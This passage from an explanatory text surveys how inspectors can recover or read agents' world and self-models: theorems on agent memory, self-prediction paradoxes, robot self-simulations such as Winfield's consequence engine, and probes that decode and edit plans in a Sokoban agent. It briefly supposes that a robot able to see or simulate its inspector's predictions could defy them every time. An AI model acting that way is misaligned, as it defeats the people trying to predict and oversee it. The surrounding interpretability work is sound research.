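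Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that agents do well on average over a set of tests, and derives a requirement on the memory of agents that cannot see everything. Suppose the robot passed a blocked entrance to the left corridor ten minutes ago. The junction looks the same as it would if the entrance had been clear. To do well on tests that depend on whether the entrance was blocked, the robot must have a different memory state in each case. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) pursues a similar idea. In earlier theorems, an inspector tells the agent which task or environment it faces and infers the model from how the agent's policy changes. Here the agent sees only its own history, so any knowledge of the world must be in its memory.

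Nayebi also shows that even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot turned left and got stuck because its load had slipped. The model gives the general success rate of right turns, but not whether the slipped load would also have caused trouble on a right turn. An inspector who wants to know whether the robot's choice caused a particular accident needs a richer model than the theorem guarantees.

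Competence is also uneven. A robot might have an accurate model of the bend and a poor one of the freight lift. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses only by its current state and goal will exceed any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it only covers goals up to a chosen depth, but a guarantee over all goals is unrealistic. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition alone. For a perfectly reliable agent, their error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* in Richens and colleagues' general bound. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input and checks whether it falls within the range implied by the agent's choices. An inspector could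 therefore use it to certify that a robot knows something she already knows, but not to learn something new from the robot.

### What competence does not guarantee

These theorems about choices apply whatever is inside the agent. A robot might have no planner, just an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The inspector could ask this robot her questions about the bend and recover 0.35 as before, but the table would not contain that number. Each answer would be a separate entry, so she could change any one answer but would have no single estimate to overwrite. The recovered model would fail the test of causal use because it is not a component of the robot.

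No real robot could store a table that size. A neural network has to compress, which makes it more plausible that many of its answers depend on one shared estimate, but the theorem does not establish this. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that a network's activations must also encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. An inspector would still have to find the model, and researchers needed probes and interventions to locate plans inside game-playing networks.

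The inspector also learns little about the agent itself from the recovered model. The figure of 0.35 depends on both the robot's width and the corridor's width, and she can't separate the two. If someone fits a wider tray, she has to start her questions again. Like any forward model, the recovered one doesn't show whether the robot will try the bend. She can find that out by giving the robot a goal and watching, but the theorem doesn't require the robot to represent its own tendencies.

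Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A robot that only makes deliveries doesn't need to know how often it misjudges doorways if the success rates it uses already reflect those errors. If it had to bet on its own future mistakes, or keep working after changes to its body, doing well might require a self-model. Whoever designs the tests therefore has some influence over whether a competent agent will have one.

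### Agents that predict their own choices

Even an agent with every incentive to model itself cannot have a complete model of its own actions if it can look up each prediction and act against it. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot a model that is meant to predict each turn before the robot makes it. She then adds a rule that the robot must look up the prediction and go the other way, so that it turns right whenever the prediction is "left". No prediction can be correct, so the model is not complete. This is a *diagonal argument*, the kind of reasoning that Alan Turing used to show that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

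Conversely, if a robot always did what the model predicted, the model would be right whatever it predicted. The model's perfect record would therefore be no evidence that it had captured anything about how the robot chooses.

Karl Popper argued in *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950) that even a fully deterministic machine could not completely predict its own future. One of his arguments is named after *Tristram Shandy*, the novel whose narrator writes his life story more slowly than he lives it. To predict itself, a machine needs a full description of its present state. But storing the description changes that state, which makes the description out of date, and correcting it changes the state again.

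Donald MacKay's *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) argues that, even if a person's brain is entirely deterministic, there is no prediction of her choice that she would be mistaken not to believe. Suppose a scientist knows everything about a woman's brain and predicts that she will order coffee. If he seals the prediction in an envelope, it can be perfectly accurate. If he shows it to her, she forms a belief about it, which changes the brain state the prediction was based on. He might allow for this and find a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. But its accuracy then depends on her believing it, so she makes no mistake if she doesn't.

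### The five-and-ten problem

Knowing one's own choice in advance can also lead to a bad one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which deals with agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this with an agent that can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The choice should be easy. But suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To work out what would happen if it took the ten, it calculates

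*P(outcome | take ten) = P(outcome and take ten) / P(take ten)*

Both numbers on the right are zero, so the answer is undefined. The agent can't compare the two bills because it has ruled one of them out.

An agent that reasons by logical proof may take a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten. Suppose it looks for proofs of what it would get from each option and takes the one with the higher payoff. If it proved the statement "If I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing," it would take the five. Proving the statement would therefore make both halves true, the first because the agent gets five dollars, and the second because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists,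 and if the agent finds it first, it takes the five.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a repair in which the agent is built to act contrary to any proof of what it will do. If it proved that it would take the five, it would take the ten. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will never find such a proof, so it can compare both options without ruling either out. The same rule made the robot's self-model fail, but here it keeps the agent from drawing premature conclusions about its own action.

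Another option is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that it never divides by zero. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes this as only a partial fix. Suppose the robot turns left only when its steering fails. Left turns will then be strongly associated with crashes, and the robot will conclude that turning left is dangerous, even if a deliberate left turn would be safe. The robot can now calculate the expected result of turning left, but it mistakes the effects of steering failure for effects of the turn.

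### Why partial models and outside inspectors escape

All these arguments are about an agent that has a prediction of its choice while it is still choosing. A robot can store its own width and believe "if I turned left, I would get wedged" without predicting which way it will turn. Craik's model of an organism's "own possible actions" needs only conditional predictions like this one. The robot could also know that it turns right at 95 per cent of junctions. The five-and-ten problem suggests that an agent may choose better if its model of itself leaves out the choice it is making.

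An outside inspector can easily predict a robot that defies its own predictions, because she can read each prediction and expect the opposite. Like MacKay's scientist with his sealed envelope, she keeps this advantage only as long as her predictions don't reach the robot. If the warehouse shows each route she predicts on a screen that the robot's camera can see, a contrarian robot can make her wrong every time. A robot that could simulate its inspector could do the same without a screen.

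Turing's result also limits outside inspectors, since it rules out a general method for predicting every possible program, however long it runs. But it does not prevent an inspector from predicting a robot that has to turn within a second. She can run an exact copy with the same inputs for a second and see which way it turns, although this alone would not explain why it turns that way.

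## Robots that carry a simulation of themselves

The theorems imply that a capable agent's choices encode a model, but not where in the agent to look for it. Some roboticists avoid this search by building the self-model themselves. Their robots run a simulation of their own body and surroundings to predict what an action would do before carrying it out. The simulation is ordinary software with named parts, so an engineer can stop it at any moment and read its predictions. Whether that is enough to know what the robot will do next depends on how the rest of the robot uses them.

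### CRONOS and SIMNOS

Owen Holland's robot CRONOS was part of a project at the universities of Essex and Bristol to build a conscious machine. His team believed that the robot would need a humanlike model of itself, and therefore a humanlike body. Most humanoid robots are conventional machines in a human shape. In *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, Holland and Knight (2006) proposed also imitating the biological structures inside the human body.

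The robot CRONOS has a life-size copy of a human skeleton, moulded by hand from a plastic that softens at 60 degrees. Its muscles are motors that wind up elastic cord. In *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, Gamez (2008) describes how, because of this design, pushing the robot's arm down also flexes the elbow, moves the shoulder, and bends and twists the spine. A heavy load in the hand also changes where a movement ends, so a controller has to predict the load's effect before the robot moves.

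SIMNOS is a simulation of CRONOS. The team gave each simulated part the right size and mass but simplified the shapes, so that a bone might become a cylinder, and modelled the muscles as springs. In a speed test, the simulation kept up with real time while 300 loose objects collided with the virtual robot and each other. At each step it produces 25 joint angles and 164 values for its 41 muscles. These numbers all have labels, unlike the activations of a trained network.

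According to Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, the team planned to use images from the robot's single eye to keep SIMNOS and its virtual surroundings up to date. The robot would then take SIMNOS offline, try out actions on it, and carry out the one it selected with its real body. A few months before the project was due to end in July 2007, the robot and the simulation were complete, but many experiments remained. Gamez did his doctoral research on SIMNOS alone because the interface to the real robot was not ready.

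*I think, therefore…* (Evans-Pughe, 2009) reports Holland's account of the delay, which was that most of the time had gone on infrastructure. The team needed another year before the robot could look at the world, put things into its model and use the model to make decisions. They had still not got CRONOS moving freely and reliably with SIMNOS running inside it. After that, Holland expected "another mountain of engineering work" on the structures that would make up SIMNOS's ideas of itself. He thought that memory, especially of past episodes, would be important. SIMNOS as built was a detailed model of a body, and the team had left most of what a person would count as self-knowledge for later. The next project, ECCEROBOT, concentrated on predicting and controlling movement.

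### Functional imagination

*Architectures for functional imagination* (Marques and Holland, 2009) defines functional imagination as a mechanism that lets an agent with a body simulate its own actions and their sensory consequences, and behave better as a result. A self-model used only for explanation does not meet this definition, because it does not improve the agent's behavior.

In *An anthropomimetic robot with imagination*, Marques, Knight and colleagues (2008) tested the idea on CRONOS. The robot had to knock down an object on a table, using a body with 42 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving. It tried out movements on SIMNOS instead of learning by trial and error with its real arm. SIMNOS drew pictures of the simulated robot and table, and the robot's sensory system used these to assess the outcome. Once it found a suitable movement, CRONOS performed it for real.

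An inspector could watch the same pictures on a monitor and see the movement before the arm made it. She would also see every failed attempt, so she would need to know that the robot stops at the first suitable movement and carries it out. Marques and colleagues published the result in a short workshop abstract that shows the procedure can work on a very complicated robot, but it gives no success rate, so we don't know how reliable the procedure is.

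A robot that tries out an action on its self-model must avoid performing the action at the same time. Gamez built a network of 17,544 simulated neurons that does this for the movements of SIMNOS's eye. The network learns what the eye sees after each movement. When the eye meets an object that the network treats as negative, the network blocks both the signals from the eye and the commands to its muscles. It then runs through the pairs of movements and views it has learned until one leads to a positive object, lifts the block, and moves the eye there.

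Gamez designed the network, but it learned its own representations, so he still had to search for them. He injected noise into the input and output layers and measured which neurons shared information with those layers. The learned contents of a designed architecture can therefore be just as hard to read as those of any other network.

The neural network reaCog, which controls a six-legged walker, makes a similar switch using an explicit model of the body. Simple local procedures normally move the legs in response to sensory signals, and "motivation units" determine which procedures can be active together. The body model is a recurrent network (its outputs feed back into it as inputs) that represents the positions of the legs and body. If the usual procedures get the walker into trouble, reaCog disconnects its motor commands from the real legs and sends them to the body model. It can then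 try a procedure from a different situation, such as a leg movement it normally uses for something else. If the movement solves the problem in the model, the real body carries it out.

The switch determines whether a command such as "lift the left middle leg" goes to the legs to be carried out or to the body model to be tried in simulation. An inspector who decoded the command without checking the switch would mistake some of the actions the walker was considering for actions it was about to take. The simulated trials also don't cover all of the walker's actions, because it uses them only when its ordinary procedures fail.

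### The parts of a consequence engine

The roboticist Alan Winfield runs a robot's simulation of itself alongside its ordinary controller. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) calls such a mechanism a *consequence engine* because it estimates what would happen if the robot took each of its possible next actions. He argues in the same paper that robots may need a form of self-awareness to be safe.

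The engine starts with an *object tracker-localiser*, which works out the positions of the robot and the objects around it, and the velocities of the moving objects. This information sets up a simulator with two parts. The *world model* represents the surroundings, including walls, holes, other robots and people. The *robot model* represents the robot's own sensors and motors. A copy of the robot's real controller runs the robot model, so the simulated robot reacts as the real one would.

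The engine then has the simulated robot try each candidate action, starting from the current situation each time. It runs each simulation for a fixed time and records where everything ended up and whether anything collided. After the last simulation, a *consequence evaluator* applies rules to the results, such as "all collisions are unsafe", and sends a list of safe actions to the real controller. The controller chooses from the list according to the robot's task.

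The engine runs a copy of the controller, but it assigns each action to the copy and predicts only what would follow. It therefore avoids the difficulties that arise when an agent predicts its own choice.

The consequence engine also leaves much of the choice to the controller. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) compares the engine to a governor, which stops the robot from doing certain things without directing it to do others. The robot can work normally with the engine switched off. An inspector can therefore learn from the engine what the robot will avoid, but may have to look at the controller to learn what it will do.

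Winfield describes a different use of self-simulation in small wheeled robots built by O'Dowd and colleagues in 2011. Each robot contained a simulator of itself and its environment. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate controllers and keeps the better ones, used the simulator to breed a new controller that replaced the working one about once a minute. The simulator could help to explain why a robot had its current controller, but between replacements the robot acted without consulting the simulator about each move.

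### Reading the robot's options before it moves

Winfield works through two imaginary situations. In the first, the robot has a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead, and four possible actions. The engine produces these results:

| Action | Distance moved | Simulated result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 5 cm | Collision | The robot hits the wall |
| Ahead | 10 cm | Collision | The robot falls into the hole |
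| Ahead right | 20 cm | No collision | The robot is safe |
| Stand still | 0 cm | No collision | The robot is safe |

The fall counts as a collision because the simulated robot hits the bottom of the hole. The evaluator passes "ahead right" and "stand still" to the controller, which will almost certainly choose "ahead right" because it takes the robot closer to its destination.

An inspector can tell from the table alone that the robot will not go left or straight ahead, and why. She can't tell which of the other two actions it will take without knowing where it is going, because it may well stand still if it has already arrived.

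She can also use the table to test whether the engine governs what the robot does. If she changes the third result to "collision", only standing still remains on the list, so the robot should stop. If it goes right anyway, the engine is not governing it. Changing the second result to "no collision" would be a poor test, because the controller might prefer to go right in either case.

In the second situation, a person is also walking towards the hole. The engine now rates how dangerous each action is for the robot and for the person, on a scale where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is fatal.

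| Action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

Under Winfield's rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the evaluator forwards the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it forwards the action least dangerous for the person. The robot therefore goes right and bumps into her.

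The collision might look like a malfunction to a bystander, but an inspector could tell from the table, before the robot moved, that it was about to hit someone because every alternative had a rating of 10 for her.

She can also work out what the rule would do in other cases. If the collision were as dangerous to the person as the hole, all four of the person's ratings would be 10. The rule would then count the person as "equally safe" in every case, and the robot would protect itself by going left or standing still. If the collision were fatal to the robot, it would still go right, because the rule ignores danger to the robot whenever the robot's choice makes any difference to the person. The robot would accept a rating of 10 for itself to lower the person's rating from 10 to 9. Its designers might not want that, and they can discover it without testing the robot with a person near a hole.

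### The 2014 trials

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built the engine for small wheeled robots called e-pucks. Robot A had the engine, and Robot H stood in for the person. Robot H drove straight ahead and used infrared sensors to avoid obstacles, but it could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres wide in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres.

Robot A depended on external equipment. A camera system tracked both robots and supplied their positions, and the engine ran on a laptop that communicated with A by Wi-Fi. The experimenters had programmed the arena into the world model in advance, so A could not respond to changes in the arena.

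The engine started a new round of simulations every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each round could cover about 300 seconds of simulated movement. The experimenters wanted to look 10 seconds ahead, so each round could test about 30 actions. Each action was a move to one point on a six-by-five grid, which covered a square metre around the hole and the goal and included some points inside the hole.

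In the first set of runs, A was alone. The experimenters placed its goal so that its attraction to the goal would have taken it straight into the hole. The engine penalised actions that ended in a fall, and A went round the hole every time. This is good evidence of causal use, because attraction alone would have taken A a different way.

The second set of runs added robot H, which was heading for the hole. A began on the same route as before. When the engine predicted that H would fall in, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and A went on to its goal. A succeeded in every run.

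Besides the engine's predictions, a second score influenced these rescues by favouring actions that took A towards H when the simulation showed that H was in danger. Winfield and colleagues say that this score was not strictly necessary but made A react significantly faster. The score is an instruction from the designers rather than a forecast, so an inspector who read only the forecasts could misjudge when A would turn.

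For the third set, the experimenters added a second stand-in, H2, so that A had two robots to rescue at about the same time. Winfield (2014) gives the results of the 33 runs in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Towards an Ethical Robot*. A rescued one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It usually had time to save at least one, but the videos showed that it would start towards one robot, turn almost immediately towards the other, and reach neither in time.

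The engine discarded its previous results each time it restarted. This made A more accurate, because it corrected errors in the simulation as A got closer to H. But nothing kept A heading toward the robot it was already approaching, so a small change in the positions could reverse its choice. The successful runs depended on chance, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, and sometimes the engine detected danger to one of them first. The experimenters could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they left it out because they thought the choice should be made on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

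The dithering shows a limit on what an inspector could learn from this engine. Every half second, she could read the predicted results of about 30 actions and, with the scores, work out A's next move. She would not find a plan to save H first and then H2, because A represented nothing beyond the move it was evaluating. To find out whether A would rescue anyone, she would have to simulate the whole encounter, including the engine's later changes of direction. If the designers made A store a target and favor keeping it, A would probably dither less, and the inspector could learn more by reading that target.

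### Speed, the reality gap and the list of actions

CRONOS's successor, the ECCEROBOT humanoid, was much harder to simulate than the e-pucks. Winfield notes that its internal model ran at about a quarter of real time on a powerful workstation. At that speed, simulating 30 actions for 10 seconds each would take 20 minutes, compared with half a second for robot A. A humanoid would have to consider far fewer actions, look less far ahead, or use a cruder simulation.

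A cruder simulation widens what roboticists call the *reality gap*, the difference between how sensors and motors perform in simulation and in the world. The simulated robot may pass an object that the real one would hit. Winfield suggests that an engine could adjust its level of detail to the danger it detects, though he regards this as a substantial research problem. The engine can also predict wrongly because the tracker misplaces an object or the simulation stops before the robot reaches the hazard. In all these cases, an inspector who reads "no collision" has read the robot's model correctly, but the robot may still crash.

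Deciding when to run the engine is also hard. Running it constantly takes a lot of computation, and the robot slows down if it has to wait for the results. Winfield proposes starting the engine when a nearby object begins to move, and perhaps slowing the robot to give the engine more time.

Finally, the engine can compare only the actions on a list it is given. The experimenters in 2014 used the same 30 or so moves in every run, because evaluating a grid over the whole arena would have taken too long. Even with a grid, the engine would miss a safe position that lay between two points. The list lets an inspector check every option the engine considers. For a robot with arms and fingers, though, a complete list would be impossibly long, so designers would need a method for proposing a few promising actions. The inspector would then have to examine that method too, since it would determine which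 actions the engine never evaluates.

Winfield argues that adding the engine to a robot cannot make it less safe. If the engine wrongly rejects a safe action, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be. If it wrongly approves a dangerous one, the robot does no worse than it would without the engine.

This holds for each mistake separately but not when both happen together. Suppose that in the first situation above, the tracker places the hole too far to the right. The engine then rejects "ahead right" and approves "ahead". The controller would have gone right safely, but without that option it may drive straight into the hole. The argument also assumes that the engine removes only actions that are dangerous to the robot. Under the rule for protecting people, a prediction about someone else can cause the engine to remove every action that is safe for the robot.

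The engine is deterministic, so the same inputs and settings always give the same results. Winfield suggests that this could let engineers check parts of the engine formally. But the 33 runs with two endangered robots had three different outcomes, because small differences in position and timing changed the engine's inputs. Even if formal checking established that the engine follows its rules, engineers would still need trials to learn what outcomes those rules produce.

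### Self-models that robots learn

Designers had to know the robot's body in advance to build these simulations. If a wheel bends or a motor weakens, a simulation built from the original design no longer matches the body. Other researchers have built robots that learn their self-models from experience, so that the models can be updated when the body changes.

Some early work used small wheeled robots called Kheperas. Gamez describes a 2003 experiment in which Holland and Rodney Goodman let a simulated Khepera follow walls and avoid obstacles. An algorithm grouped its sensor readings and motor commands into a few recurring combinations. One might be "wall close on the right, moving straight ahead". The robot stored its experience as a sequence of these combinations, with the number of times each was repeated.

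The researchers could plot each movement in the sequence with the range sensor readings to draw a map of the environment as the robot had stored it. The model was accurate enough to control the robot, and it could also detect anomalies. So a learned model can be readable if it consists of a few distinct pieces. However, each piece combines information about the robot and the wall, so an inspector could not have examined the robot's part separately.

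In work reported in 2005, Tom Ziemke and colleagues evolved two small neural networks for a simulated Khepera robot, one to turn sensor readings into movements and one to predict the next readings. They then "blindfolded" the robot by replacing its sensor readings with its own predictions. It behaved much as before, but the activity of its internal units was very different. A probe trained on the robot while it was using its sensors might therefore fail when the robot was relying on its predictions, which is when an inspector would most want to know what it was predicting.

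In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that learned the structure of its own body. It used a record of its motor commands and the sensor readings that followed, such as how far its body tilted, to build and test the candidate body models discussed earlier. Suppose one candidate has four complete legs and another has a short front left leg. If the robot pushes down with its front left leg, the first model predicts that the body will tilt and the second predicts that it will hardly move. The tilt the robot measures is then evidence against one of the models.

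The finished model predicts how the body will move if the motors follow a given series of commands. The robot used it to find a way to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait. Winfield points out that the model covers only the robot and not its environment. It can help the robot walk with a damaged leg, but not avoid a hole.

A person can read this model directly because it is a simulation made of body parts. If the robot has learned that one leg is shorter than the others, the short leg appears in the model. An engineer can compare it with the real leg and could also correct the model by hand.

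Lipson's group later built the self-model from a neural network instead of simulated body parts. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) surrounded a robot arm with cameras and recorded it in many positions. They trained a network to predict whether any part of the robot will occupy a given point in space when its joints are at given angles. To check whether the arm would hit a cup, a planner can query the network at points all over the cup. The model was accurate to about one per cent of the workspace, or about a centimetre for a workspace a metre across. When the researchers damaged the robot, it could detect and locate the damage by comparing the model with what the cameras recorded, and then update the model.

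An engineer who opened this network would find only weights, but she can query it. If she chooses a posture and tests points a centimetre apart throughout a cubic metre, the million outputs will form a three-dimensional picture of the robot's body as the model predicts it in that posture. She can repeat this for any posture, including ones the robot has never taken. The picture is easy to understand, but it does not show how the network stores the length of the forearm.

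Chen and colleagues' training method needed depth information, but *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, first posted in 2023 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) showed that ordinary two-dimensional video could be enough. The robot learns from a short video of its own movements. Its network predicts the body's three-dimensional shape for a given set of motor commands. During training, the researchers project this prediction onto a flat image and compare it with the video. The robot used the model to plan movements, and it could detect abnormalities in its body and recover from damage. As with the earlier network, a person can see the predicted body by drawing the network's output, but not by reading its weights.

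None of these body models selects the robot's actions, so an inspector who wants to know what the robot will do still has to look at its planner. The difference between the two kinds of body model matters most when she finds a mistake. She can correct the length of a leg in the four-legged robot's model by changing a number, but no single number in the neural networks stands for the length of the forearm, so she would have to collect new images, retrain the network, and check that its model of the rest of the body had not changed.

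## Plans found inside game-playing agents

Games are useful for studying how agents plan because the rules are simple and researchers can replay every move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues built to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans explicitly by learning a model of the game and running Monte Carlo tree search on it. The search builds a tree of possible move sequences, uses the model to estimate how well each would turn out, and chooses the move with the best long-run prospects.

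Programmers wrote MuZero's search by hand, so they can list every sequence of moves in the tree along with its estimate. The model is harder to read because it represents each future position as a list of numbers, which need not match anything a person would recognise, such as where the pieces stand. An inspector could learn that MuZero ranks one line of play above another. Replaying both lines on a real board would show her where the moves lead, but not what MuZero predicted would happen.

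The Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no hand-written search and no separate model of the game. But researchers have found a plan in its activations, drawn it on the board as arrows, and changed the agent's route by editing the plan.

### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the version these studies use, the board has 8 by 8 playable squares, with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The agent cannot pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push at the start can make the puzzle unsolvable.

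The DRC agent stores its activations in grids of the same shape as the board. Each grid is a *channel*, and each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, so every square of the board has 32 numbers in each layer. A layer updates the numbers at a square from the numbers at that square and its immediate neighbours, using small grids of weights, called *kernels*, that are the same everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network makes three passes, or *ticks*, through all three layers. It carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

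Researchers train the agent by model-free reinforcement learning. It receives a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. The training includes no example solutions and doesn't require the agent to predict the next board.

The trained agent behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made it wait six steps at the start of each level while its network kept running. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by 4.7 percentage points. But an agent that relies on learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra computation, so the improvement does not establish whether the network forms a plan.

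### A plan on a small board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. To look for plans in this network, they first had to guess what form a plan would take, and they proposed two concepts that apply to each square separately.

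*Agent approach direction* records whether the agent will step onto a given square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. *Box push direction* records whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way it will push the next one. Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each episode ended.

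A 4-by-4 board is enough to show how someone could read and change such a plan. Suppose only two of the numbers at each square matter, one for "a box will go down from here" and one for "a box will go right from here". The values below are invented, and blank squares have zeros.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | Agent | | | |
| **Row 2** | | Box (0.9, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.1) |
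| **Row 3** | | (0.8, 0.1) | | (0.2, 0.1) |
| **Row 4** | | (0.1, 0.8) | (0.0, 0.9) | Target |

An inspector starts at the box. The first number is larger there, so the box will go down to row 3. It will then go down to row 4 and right twice to the target. The inspector can also work out the agent's own moves. The agent has to stand above the box to push it down, so it will begin by moving right. After pushing the box down twice, it has to go left and then down to get to the left of the box before it can push right twice. The map of box pushes shows four of these seven moves. A map of the agent's movements would show the other three.

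To change the plan, she takes the weights that a probe uses to detect "right" and adds them to the numbers at the box's square. If those weights are (−0.5, 1), the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.4, 1.2), and the box's first arrow points right. She also adds the weights for "never" to the remaining squares of the old route. If the network uses the map, it should now form a route that goes right twice and then down twice.

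The agent's first move should then change from right to down, because the agent has to get to the left of the box before it can push the box right. An edit that only nudged the agent's next move to the right, without changing its whole route, would leave the first move as it was.

### What the probes read

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent and fitted probes to its activations. Each probe took as input only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer and predicted one of the five values, so it had just 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

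Accuracy would be a poor measure here. The agent never pushes a box off most squares, and a probe that always answered "never" would be right about nine times in ten. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall *R* (the share of true cases it finds):

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

For box pushes, the probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given the board instead of the activations scored 0.31 for "right" and zero for the others. For the agent's own movements, the probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84, while the probes given the board scored at most 0.23.

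The comparison favors the activations, because a single square of the board shows only whether it holds a wall, a box and so on, which is not enough to tell which way a box will go. When the researchers gave the probes a patch of 3 by 3 squares, the scores from the board rose to about 0.4 for box pushes, while those from the second layer's activations hardly changed, at 0.93 to 0.94. Still, even a larger probe of this simple kind cannot solve a Sokoban puzzle. The baselines show that the network, not the probe, computed the route, but they do not show that the activations predict the agent's behavior better than an outsider with a good Sokoban solver could.

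Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent's plan was instead a schedule of "my action in one step", "my action in two steps" and so on up to ten. Probes with 10,240 weights, which saw a whole layer at once, predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that saw the board, so the plan was not a schedule. An inspector can therefore read from the agent's map where boxes will go and in which direction, but often cannot tell which of several marked paths the agent will follow first. If the researchers had tested only for a schedule, they might have concluded that the agent had no readable plan.

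### How a plan forms

Bush and colleagues decoded the map after every tick to see how it developed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they joined. Computer scientists call this *bidirectional search*, and it is efficient because each half covers only part of the distance.

In one level, the shortest route for a box led down into a corridor. Pushing the box in would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side of the box it needed to push next. The map showed this route after the first tick, but over the following ticks it changed to a longer route that worked. The researchers also changed levels while the agent was playing. When they built a wall across a planned route, the agent found another. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map changed to include the shortcut in three of their five examples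 and stayed the same in the other two.

The researchers designed these levels by hand to make plans easy to see, so the levels show what the agent can do but not how often it does it. Some numerical support comes from 1,000 episodes in which Bush and colleagues forced the agent to wait five steps before moving. Over the 15 extra ticks, the decoded map became a steadily better prediction of the agent's later behaviour.

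Another experiment used levels with one box and target at the entrance to a dead-end corridor and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting when the corridor was two squares long, two steps of waiting at ten squares, and three at fourteen. One would expect this if the agent has to build its route backward from the far end before the route can affect its first move.

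Those levels also suggest that someone who can read the agent's internal state could predict its behaviour better than an outsider with a solver. In the examples with the longest corridors, the map at the third tick showed the agent stepping into the box and sealing the corridor, and the agent did this when it had no time to wait. An outsider using a solver would have wrongly predicted that the agent would make the correct first move.

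Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tested a similar probe on standard levels from the hardest set. It correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Predictions that far ahead are hard to explain as a by-product of choosing the next move.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues then edited the map as described for the small board. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short option. The researchers wrote "never" on the short option and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level using the long option. As a control, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size.

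| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random edits on the agent's path varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some random weights must have diverted it quite often. The trained probes were far more reliable.

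A sceptic could object that writing "never" along a path might change the agent's picture of the board rather than its plan, so that the agent goes round the path as it would a real wall. In an additional experiment, Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits and wrote only the directions for the long option. The success rate fell a good deal for the agent's path but much less for the box's route. The objection therefore applies to some extent to the higher figures in the table, and less to the lower ones.

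Edits could also make the agent play better. In 200 further levels with corridors, the agent failed every time unless it had time to wait. It could solve levels without waiting after a single arrow was written on the map to show either the agent entering the corridor or the first box moving out of the way. Random damage to a network would be unlikely to do this. The result depended on the layer. In the second layer, the edit to the agent's path was highly successful, but the edit to the box's route did no better than random weights.

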